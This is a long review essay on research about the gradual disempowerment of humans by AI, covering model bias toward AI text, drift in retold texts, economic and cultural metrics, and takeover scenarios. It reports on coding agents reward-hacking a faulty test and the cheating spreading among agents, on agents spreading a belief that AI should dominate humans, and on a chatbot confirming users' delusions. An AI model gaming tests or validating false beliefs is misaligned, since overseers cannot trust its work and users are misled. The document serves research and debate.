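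Yu (2025) suggested in a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that the models might be reacting to style or to real differences in quality rather than discriminating against humans. Human texts, especially by amateurs, may be less polished. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that experts typically write product descriptions and paper abstracts, although the film summaries came from Wikipedia's volunteer editors. Kulveit and colleagues also count a model's preference for model-written text as bias only to the extent that it exceeds people's preference for the same text. They accepted that style might be the cause, but thought the effect on human sellers would be the same.

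This is a good answer, at least for products. If only other machines rate an advertisement as "better", a seller who writes well for human buyers will still lose sales. To avoid this, sellers would have to pay for a good model to write for them, a cost Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax".

A later re-analysis makes the finding more relevant to culture. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 recorded choices and tested whether each model favoured its own writing. On average, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the text's popularity and the chooser's general preference for model-written text would predict, a difference within the margin of error. The models therefore seem to like the same kind of writing, whichever model produced it. If that is true of AI systems generally, a text that suits one of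 them will suit most of them, and human writers will face pressure from most of them at once.

The experiment doesn't show how strong the preference is compared with things buyers care about, such as price and durability. Both texts in a pair described the same product, so the models could not choose a worse one. An assistant might favor AI prose when the products are identical and still buy the cheaper or sturdier one when they differ. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may choose differently.

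In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found that models also favour AI as a subject. When people asked for advice on investments, studies, careers or start-ups, most of the models' lists included AI, usually in first place. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the salary models predicted by about 10%. This may simply reflect enthusiasm for AI in their training text, but such advice could lead more people to work on AI and invest in it.

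### What changes when models retell a text

Psychologists have long studied cultural transmission with a version of the telephone game, in which each person retells a story to the next. In chains of people, negative, social and stereotypical information tends to survive best. Language models share many of these biases, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*. But in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, people invented more than ChatGPT did as they retold the story, and sometimes switched to another character's point of view.

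Small biases can add up over many retellings. According to an overview of this research in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), theorists predict that if each learner sees only the previous learner's version, the content will drift towards what the learners already expected. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) looked for this drift in six language models. They started with 20 human texts and had models rephrase, continue or take inspiration from the previous version 50 times in a row.

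To measure the drift, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the original:

final = I + s × original.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeated chains converge on I/(1 − s), which they call an *attractor*. For example, if I is 0.3 and s is 0.4 for how positive a text sounds, the attractor is 0.5. A cheerful text that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.66 after one chain of 50 retellings and 0.56 after a second. A gloomy one that starts at 0.1 rises to 0.34 and then 0.44.

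Perez and colleagues found attractors for every model, task and property they tested. Rude and abusive language almost disappeared. The attractors were stronger when the instructions gave the models more freedom, for example to continue a text rather than rephrase it. A single retelling often predicted the final result poorly. In one comparison, Mistral 7B at first produced less abusive text than Llama 3 8B, but after nine retellings Llama's text was much less abusive than Mistral's.

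In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and chains of 100 steps. Each copy of the model received a text and had to share the important parts with the next. One text, an invented news story about a city renovating its libraries, contained 26 details such as names, dates and quotations. On average, fewer than nine survived, and the story shrank from 195 words to about 50. The city's name always survived. Quotations and cautious wording, including a councilman's warning that costs were likely to rise, mostly disappeared within three steps.

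They also wrote ten versions of a claim about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. After retelling, all ten sounded moderately confident. Retellings of a text that presented three views on data privacy kept fewer than one of them on average. An excited post about a new job, full of capital letters, lost almost half its measured emotional intensity. Readers found the retold versions more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts.

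That last result is the most worrying, because readers trusted the text more after it had lost much of the evidence they would need to judge it. But an instruction to share the important parts encourages shortening, and most news is retold far fewer than a hundred times. Even so, most of the lost details had disappeared within 20 steps, and the most fragile within one to three. Ghafouri and Ferrara didn't test chains of people under the same instructions, so we can't tell whether people would have preserved more.

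Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce more extreme ideologies, but in both studies the models made texts calmer, more moderate and more alike. So far, the experiments are better evidence that AI could make culture bland than that it could make it more extreme. However, the chains included no audience choosing between competing versions, and a company that rewarded its AI for attracting attention might get very different texts.

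### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

A culture includes norms about what its members may do, as well as texts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how one such norm spread among AI agents, here meaning copies of a language model that work on a task with tools and little supervision. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and recorded his predictions before each one.

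Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could check its code with a set of tests. One test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests and told agents who couldn't complete the task to stop and explain why. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

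Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled each submission in the record as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents that cheated after seeing an accepted cheat wrote their own code rather than pasting their teammate's.

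The agents could have learned two things from the record: how to cheat, and that cheating was allowed. To separate these, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a line to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut the share of agents who cheated from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats still cheated. Approval therefore made a large difference, but seeing a method that worked also mattered.

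Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent in each network that cheated in every round, and nobody labelled any code as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12% were cheating after three rounds.

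This is direct evidence that a norm can pass between machines without any person having to adopt it, approve of it or repeat it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture depends on this being possible, which it wasn't before AI agents existed.

The cheating norm did not last very long, though. When an agent that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, it cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. But a fresh agent that took over with only the first one's notes cheated 39% of the time. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Human norms survive because children and newcomers learn them, and new agents mostly did not learn this one.

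Cheating also had no consequences for these agents. A software company whose agents faked their tests would sell faulty programs and lose customers, much as harmful practices have always hurt those who adopt them. That limit on cheating remains as long as the customers are people who notice the faults. The result also depends on the model, because Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems.

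Ideas can also spread between agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six a cause to promote and let it message the others, whose task was to write software. To find persuasive messages, the researchers had another model rewrite the first agent's instructions over several generations and kept the versions that spread best. In one team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, a love of whales spread so well that the agents started a project to preserve whale sounds. They recorded the project in memory files, which can preserve an idea after an agent's working memory is wiped.

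The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents and two other models, but not among Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped almost all of them. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". They also noticed that the same themes, such as consciousness, resonance and science fiction, recurred in successful messages whatever cause the messages promoted. This matches what Kulveit and colleagues predicted more closely than Sydney does, because the process that produced these themes selected messages only for how well they spread among machines.

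### Can people still choose what they consume?

These experiments show that language models have preferences people don't share and can pass ideas and norms to each other. None of them shows that machines are displacing human culture or making it worse for people. Whether that happens depends on how much people leave to the machines, and a critic in the paper's forum discussion thought people would keep the important choices for themselves.

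The critic who had earlier listed three conditions that would make complete disempowerment unlikely argued that people would still be able to choose what to read and watch, and that if AI manipulation became obviously bad, they would notice before it was too late. The critic also argued that new media tools would help all sides about equally, so there was no particular reason to expect them to favour conflict over peace.

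One of the paper's authors replied that he or she wasn't sure where they disagreed. The paper doesn't assume that people lose this choice, and the author didn't see why having it would help. The critic explained that the question was whether AI-made content and artificial friends could fool everyone so badly that they failed to resist the other changes. The critic argued that if the media had persuaded a tenth of the population to prefer golden statues of AI gods to food, the rest would surely see what was happening. Another participant answered that manipulation might become obvious only after it had changed what people wanted, and expected people to love AI and willingly accept the loss of influence.

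The critic is probably right about golden statues. A slow change in taste is harder to notice, since people judge their culture by standards they learned from it. Foot-binding looked normal to most parents who practised it. But parents gave it up once campaigners showed them an alternative, so people can revise such standards if they still hear from critics.

Choosing what to consume also doesn't help when a machine has already narrowed the options. A reader who finds AI-written novels dull can buy a different novel, but a carpenter who sells chairs online has no such choice if customers shop through AI assistants that favor advertisements written by other models. Customers can switch assistants, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that people shape how machines behave by selecting among algorithms. But switching won't help much if all the assistants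 have the same bias. Customers would complain about a chair that broke, but they wouldn't know to complain if the assistants had left out a better one.

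## Measuring human influence: the proposed metrics and current data

If people can lose influence without noticing, a way to measure it would help. Kulveit and colleagues list measurement first among their proposed research directions. They suggest metrics for the economy, culture and politics, and want researchers to track how changes in one affect the others. They also concede that many of these systems have no outside reference point. Researchers have no society with a known amount of human influence to check a metric against.

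"Gradual Disempowerment" leaves three questions open: how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, whether there are tipping points and where they are, and how to tell whether a remedy is working.

### Income and work

The most familiar economic metric is the labour share of income. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7% for American businesses outside farming (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026), the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports a long decline, from 66.2% in late 1960 to between 54% and 57% for most of the period since 2010, and 53.7% at the start of 2026.

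These figures are hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper, which describes the US labour share as "remarkably stable" at around 60% for over a century. Part of the gap comes from definitions. The official series covers about three quarters of the economy and leaves out government, for example. Statisticians also have to estimate how much of a self-employed person's income is pay. They assume that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees in their sector, so if those employees average $40, a plumber with her own business who works 2,000 hours is counted as earning $80,000 in wages, whatever she really made. A different measure, workers' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, stood at 49.6% in the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which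 workers got less than half. But definitions can't explain a fall of more than 13 points within a single series, so the paper's baseline was less stable than it suggests.

Most of this decline happened before AI could have caused it. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, dates its start to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). In Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says labor's share could fall below 50%. He also thinks the productivity gains behind the decline largely predate the AI boom.

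The labour share fell faster during 2026, losing a full percentage point in two quarters, about ten times its average pace since 1960. Most of that drop came in the second quarter, when hours worked rose slightly. The labour share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by its price. In that quarter, labour cost per unit rose at an annual rate of 1.3% and prices at 7.0%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That difference alone would lower the share from 53.7% to about 53%. Roytburg mentions inflation driven by oil, which can lower the labour share even if machines replace no workers.

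Productivity growth hasn't yet departed from its long-run trend either. Output per hour jumped in the third quarter, but since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with a long-run average of 2.2%. Hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation over the year to the third quarter, a small example of wages growing while labour's share shrinks.

Kulveit and colleagues want statistics that track AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital. No official series does this. When a firm replaces a clerk with software, the accounts record a payment to a software company instead of the clerk's wage, and that company divides the payment among its staff, suppliers and owners. Nothing in the accounts identifies the work as AI's. Spending on equipment is easier to see. Roytburg cites net American imports of large computers at an annual rate of $450 billion, up from about $50 billion through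 2023. This indicates how much companies are investing in AI, but it doesn't measure how much work AI does.

Employment in jobs that AI can already do is a more direct measure. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries as chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This looks like the beginning of what the paper predicts, in one of the occupations where one would expect it first. But the decline has been gradual, and the Philippine industry was still hiring in 2025.

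Job counts can also miss the change that matters most. MIT researchers who studied more than 20 companies found staff moving into supervising AI, a shift that might not appear in employment statistics. Whether these people have kept their influence depends on having the time to understand what the system is doing and the authority to stop it, which can't be determined from their job titles.

The paper also proposes tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the scale of "unsupervised AI spending". There are no good figures for either, though the second has become a practical question. Fortune reported that since 2 December 2026, anyone who pays OpenAI $20 a month can have a personal agent, called a Dot, that can send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people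 in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with a rival agent, Muse. That figure doesn't show how much the agents buy or how much of that buying is unsupervised. A user whose agent reorders her usual detergent is still in charge, but she gives up more control if it picks her insurance and she never looks at the alternatives. The companies could probably use their payment records to distinguish the two cases, at least roughly, by checking how often users see a choice before the agent pays.

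### Machine-made culture and companions

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues want to measure how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI have become. They also want tests of whether models can move people emotionally, write persuasive prose and invent ideologies, because most benchmarks focus on technical subjects.

The best-known estimate of AI-written content comes from Graphite, a search-marketing firm. It ran detection software on 65,000 English-language web articles and reported in October 2025 that about half of new ones were mostly AI-generated, a share that had levelled off since late 2024. Detectors make mistakes, and the newest articles in the sample are from May 2025, when models were much weaker. More importantly, the figure gives an article with no readers the same weight as one with a million. Graphite also found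 that people had written 86% of the articles that ranked in Google searches. For a metric about *widely consumed* content, 14% is therefore a better guess than 50%, although it isn't weighted by readership either.

AI is also common in writing that people wouldn't think of as culture. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that by late 2024 language models had produced or substantially altered up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and about 14% in United Nations press releases. A press officer who asks a model to tidy up her own announcement has arguably lost no influence over it, but if she publishes the model's output unchanged, the model has determined what the announcement emphasizes. The estimates don't distinguish between these cases.

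Estimates of AI companionship vary widely depending on what is measured. In a 2025 survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one at least a few times a month. In the same year, economists working with OpenAI found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, though that was nearly 50 million of the roughly 2.5 billion messages it handled each day. The two findings are compatible, since many people may try something that takes up little of their time, and people who want a companion may prefer a product designed to be one. Neither figure measures how deeply people are involved. It would be more useful to know whether heavy users see their friends less, and whose advice they follow when a friend and a chatbot disagree.

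### Laws, courts and armies

The political metrics include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and the security forces. Complexity is a poor guide by itself, because tax codes were hard to read long before language models existed and a government could also use AI to shorten its laws.

AI has begun to write laws, though the evidence is mostly a handful of examples. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed an ordinance about stolen water meters, and the councillor who proposed it revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help draft and amend legislation. In a UNESCO survey of judges, lawyers and other court staff, published in 2024, 44% had used AI tools for work, but only 9% had received guidelines or training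 from their organisation. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors, and later explained that their staff had used AI to help draft them. The judges were able to withdraw the rulings because other people had read them and objected. That is a good sign of remaining human control, but a count of AI-assisted rulings would not include it.

On the security forces, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes software from defence contractors that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes sequences of steps for attacking a target. Several contractors have partnerships with leading AI companies. The Pentagon's plan for linking its forces relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information, and includes connecting the system that controls nuclear weapons. Congress's auditors have recommended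 that the Pentagon develop a framework for measuring its progress on the plan as a whole. The Pentagon's need for such a framework suggests that outsiders are unlikely to know how much of its decision-making has moved to machines.

Fujimoto and Benz explain why outsiders would struggle to measure human influence. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. An inspector who saw an officer approve a strike couldn't tell whether the officer had considered the decision or just accepted the machine's recommendation.

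Kulveit and colleagues also want indicators of how power moves between systems, such as AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, is a clear case of technology wealth flowing into politics. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. But the donors decide how to use the money, so for now the fund is better evidence of power concentration than of humans losing influence to AI. An early warning of that loss would be AI systems choosing which candidates to fund while their owners only approve the budget.

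### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how AI affects its individual users. Two of its four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on the 2025 paper. The other two were at Anthropic, whose chatbot they studied.

They call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into caring less about the forest. Or she might be short of time and let it draft a public comment that doesn't reflect her view.

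Because a transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could have one of these effects. A severe case involving beliefs would be a chatbot confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. One involving value judgements would be a user systematically leaving moral questions to the AI, and one involving actions would be a user handing over many decisions in different parts of life.

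The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model screened out conversations with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, and wrote summaries so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
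| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% each |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action that didn't fit their values | 0.018% |
| User in a severely vulnerable state | About 0.3% |

The rates are low, but at the first row's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The rates also vary by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health care, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

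In some conversations, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" to users who believed they were being followed. In others, it scripted romantic messages and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users sent what it wrote and came back upset, saying "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found about 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe attachment to the AI, roughly 0.3% of the sample. Users most often treated it as a substitute for a therapist, and many others treated it as a romantic partner.

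In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which the user had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average only where users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, and in those cases users often expressed regret. This fits Oberman's warning about advisers that seek approval, since a company that trained on these ratings could end up rewarding conversations that risk disempowering users.

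Sharma and colleagues tested that possibility too. They wrote 360 prompts meant to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of the scoring models from training to pick the best. This selection did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. The result is reassuring about the worst case, in which training encourages such answers, but it also means that ordinary training did little to discourage them.

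In the rated conversations, moderate and severe disempowerment potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why. New Claude models came out at about that time, but users may instead have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or the people who leave ratings may have changed.

The figures should be treated with some caution. In a test set, the model's rating was within one level of a human's for more than 95% of conversations. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only for the severe cases. The study covers one week of a single company's chatbot and tracks conversations rather than people, so someone who acted on bad advice and never returned would not be counted as harmed.

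The study's link to the societal argument is a hypothesis. Sharma and colleagues expect that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. They mention that members of the House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches, which can let them give more speeches than members who don't. If the drafts shift speeches slightly away from what members believe, and members who use them do better, politics could drift even though a person delivers every speech. The study contains no evidence on whether this happens. Researchers could test it by asking members for their views before they see a draft and comparing those views with the speeches they give.

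### Doctors who lost some of their skill

Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment by this definition. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still get where she wants to go with GPS. This seems right as long as the GPS works and whoever controls it lets her choose the route.

A worrying medical example comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. Endoscopists' work includes searching the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors' clinics had introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen. In examinations *without* the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards, a relative fall of 21%.

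Six patients in every hundred is a large difference, but this was not a randomised experiment, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same months. The result also does not show that patients were worse off overall, since the AI may find more than the doctors missed. It is more relevant to whether people could take the work back. If a hospital's doctors need the software to do their job properly, the hospital has less bargaining power when the supplier raises its price. A government whose officials could no longer draft a law themselves would have the same problem.

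Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use this result in a model of the tipping points that Kulveit and colleagues ask about. Let H be human skill and D the fraction of the work that people delegate, both between 0 and 1. Skill changes over time according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

In the model, people learn through practice, more easily if they already know something, and they also forget. They delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. In simulations, skill stays above 0.80 as long as the AI's ability is below 0.80 on the same scale. Skill then drops sharply, to 0.59 when the AI reaches 0.85 and 0.16 when it reaches 0.90. People who have lost nearly all their skill also relearn very slowly, even without the AI.

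The idea of a cliff is important because a government watching a slow decline might think it had plenty of time. The number given for the cliff is much less believable. Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate for endoscopists to a single result, and 0.02 a week produces a 21% loss in 12 weeks only if the doctors delegated everything, but they were still examining some patients without AI. The main statistical test uses school mathematics scores and internet access from 2003 to 2022, a period that includes the pandemic and provides little evidence about AI. By the model's own measure, which compares AI with experts on standard tests, GPT-4 passed the threshold in March 2023.

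On the third question, whether remedies work, Park and colleagues cite a good example from education. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some students unrestricted access to GPT-4, and these students later scored 17% lower than a comparison group in an exam without it. Others had a version that gave hints instead of answers, and their scores did not fall. Taking the AI away and seeing what people can still do is a fairly simple way to tell whether it is helping them or displacing them, and companies and ministries could try it for a day.

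### From use to influence

None of these numbers measures influence, so an index that combined them would not measure disempowerment. The labour share can fall to almost nothing without people losing control, as it does for the household in Korinek and Suh's model. Figures on use can also mislead, since an executive who dictates to a secretary writes nothing herself but keeps all her authority. Even in the Claude study, Sharma and colleagues deliberately set power aside. They allow that a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values could be empowered within it, even though he remains in prison.

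There is also no agreed baseline. Suppose a survey found that AI made 30% of large corporate decisions. We wouldn't know whether that was a lot, because nobody counted how many such decisions executives effectively left to committees, consultants and spreadsheets in 2015.

People have influence over an outcome if it would have been different had they wanted something else. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) tried to measure this directly by comparing what Americans at different incomes wanted on 1,779 policy questions with what the government did. Once they accounted for the wishes of the well-off and of interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no separate effect. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of these questions, so average citizens usually got what they wanted, if only by coincidence.

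Evidence on how closely policy follows public opinion is awkward for the 2025 paper, because it suggests that ordinary people's independent influence may have been small even while the economy still needed nearly all of them. But the same method could show changes over time. Researchers could repeat it every few years, in several countries, to see whether policy follows public opinion less closely where AI has taken over more of the work. They could run a similar test in markets by having a thousand households tell their shopping agents to avoid a particular company, then measuring how much of their spending moved.

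The following readings would help to decide whether the paper is right.

| What to measure | Would support the paper | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share and public policy | Where labour's share falls most, policy follows public opinion less | Labour's share falls a long way and policy follows opinion as closely as before |
| Decisions by AI in firms and ministries | People overrule the AI less often, and their objections change less | People delegate more but can still change course when they want to |
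| Culture | People's tastes shift towards what models produce, even where they say they would rather they didn't | AI-written text multiplies, but people's attention stays with work they value on reflection |
| Skills | Organisations can't manage without AI even after months of retraining | Modest regular practice keeps skills alive |
| Ownership | AI systems keep and reinvest income that no person can claim | Income goes to human owners who can still redirect it |

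The first row matters most because it tests the central claim. A prosperous economy would not count against the paper, since Kulveit and colleagues expect relative disempowerment to look like prosperity. It is therefore important to agree in advance on how to interpret the results. Otherwise, believers could treat good news as hiding disempowerment, and sceptics could attribute every bad sign to another cause.

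Policy responsiveness is slow to measure, however. Gilens and Page published their results twelve years after the last policy question in their data. Overruling and skill are less conclusive measures, but an organisation could start recording them this month, while it still has staff who remember how to do the work.

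## Scenarios and expert estimates: from lost influence to extinction or permanent loss

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the loss of human influence could end in extinction or something equally final. That is worse than a society in which work earns almost nothing and governments ignore public opinion, because people living in such a society might one day take back control. Their summary covers the step from lost influence to this final outcome in a single sentence. They argue that people need a lot of land, energy and other resources to live well, and couldn't insist on getting them if they had permanently lost their influence everywhere.

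### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He treats a decade-long Nazi-style Reich as a horrific but endurable disaster, because humanity could recover. Permanent enslavement of everyone would be existential even if nobody died. *Existential Risk* (2013) revised the definition to refer to the potential for "desirable future development", which makes the value judgement explicit. It also distinguished four types of existential catastrophe: extinction, permanent stagnation, an advanced future with flaws that nobody can repair, and a good future that later comes to ruin.

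In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He included inescapable dystopias, which he divided according to who wants them. A small group may impose one on everyone else, or people may choose one by mistake. A dystopia that nobody wants may also persist because the structure of society prevents people from coordinating to change it. Gradual disempowerment is closest to this last kind.

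| Outcome | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Yes |
| Billions die, but the survivors can rebuild | No |
| A world dictatorship falls after ten years | No |
| A world dictatorship never falls | Yes, if it destroys most of humanity's potential |
| People live well but can never again change how the world is run | Yes, on the same condition |

Sienicki and Sienicki describe people's effective influence at a given time on a scale from 0 to 1, and separately consider the probability that people will keep or regain it. Estonia under Soviet rule would have scored close to 0 for decades, but it regained independence in 1991. Permanent disempowerment therefore requires more than a low score, and even a long period without recovery doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

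Extinction requires a further argument, because people live almost everywhere and some depend very little on modern infrastructure. A process that ruined every bank and government would not necessarily kill subsistence farmers in the highlands of New Guinea.

### Necessities priced out of reach

In the most concrete route that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, machines outbid people for land, energy and other necessities, a possibility that Korinek and Stiglitz feared.

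In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud said he expects a long and pleasant period first, with people enjoying luxury apartments while almost every product and service gets cheaper. He expects the frightening part to begin once the machine economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource, such as land or power, runs short. He had no strong opinion about which resource it would be.

Suppose a household has a fixed income of $20,000 a year and its basic needs cost $5,000. If that cost rises by 10% a year relative to income, needs take up 40% of the household's income after five years and 65% after ten. They become unaffordable after t years, where

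5,000 × 1.1^t = 20,000.

This gives t = ln 4 / ln 1.1, or about 15 years. If the cost rose by 5% a year instead, the household would have about 28 years. Some kinds of ownership and government payments can change the result a great deal.

| The household's position | Years until it can't afford its needs |
|---|---|
| Fixed income of $20,000 | 15 |
| The same, with $1,000 of the income coming from land and energy shares | 16 |
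| Fixed income plus a fixed payment of $10,000 a year | 19 |
| Fixed income and a home of its own, so that it buys only $2,000 of its needs | 24 |
| $5,000 of the $20,000 comes from land and energy shares | Never |
| A payment that covers its needs and rises with their cost | Never, while someone keeps paying |

The table assumes that income from the shares grows as fast as the cost of the household's needs. The fixed payment raises its income by half but gives it only about four more years. Owning a home helps more, although food and energy still get more expensive. To be safe indefinitely, the household needs income that keeps up with prices, and a quarter of its original income would be enough.

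By the thirtieth year, the household's needs would cost about $87,000, which a government might still find easy to pay. If total output grew by 18% a year, as in Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation, the share of output required to meet everyone's needs would fall by about two-thirds in the first 15 years, so supporting the household would be much more affordable by the time its money ran out.

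People could also lose access to goods without any shortage of land or energy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that firms might find it more profitable to serve machines, stop producing for people, and let the supply chains people depend on decay. Fixed costs would speed this up. For example, if an insulin factory costs $100 million a year to run and has a million customers, each must pay $100. If only 100,000 can still pay, each must pay $1,000, so more of them drop out and the price rises again. Virtual worlds and mood-improving drugs might be plentiful at the same time.

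The weakest assumption in this route is that governments wouldn't make the owners of scarce resources share. Hundreds of millions of voters would feel the price increases long before anyone starved. The route therefore depends on people having already lost much of their political influence, and rising prices don't explain that loss.

### Industry that destroys what people need

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) told a story about a "production web". Software companies sell AI assistants that help managers run their firms. The assistants work so well that managers hand most of their work over to them, and companies that don't do so fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotics begin to trade mainly with each other, until as a group they need nothing from anyone else. They replace their remaining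 workers and give them very generous retirement packages.

The companies then start using digital currencies because banks are too slow, so regulators can no longer follow the money. Courts can't easily show that the companies are harming anyone, because the main test in competition law is whether consumers are better off, and goods have never been cheaper. Eventually people agree that the companies aren't serving humanity's long-term interests, but by then the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies keep producing, and gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

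Critch wrote several versions of the story. In one, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules. Every version ends the same way, which he compares to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the others keep walking and she catches up. Similarly, fixing or shutting down a single company might make little difference to the outcome.

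He later named the process *industrial dehumanization* in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024). Industries that machines need, such as mining, construction and freight, would expand, while those that serve only people, such as health care, farming and education, would shrink. One reader called the division "a suspiciously high level of abstraction" and predicted that a more detailed account would reveal a flaw.

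In the environmental scenario, heat could become dangerous sooner than a lack of oxygen would. Burning all the world's fossil fuel would use up only a percent or two of the oxygen in the air. The world uses roughly 20 terawatts of power. If that grew by 10% a year for 70 years, it would reach nearly 16,000 terawatts, about an eighth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. A simple calculation suggests that this would warm the planet by about 9°C, unless most of the power came from sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway.

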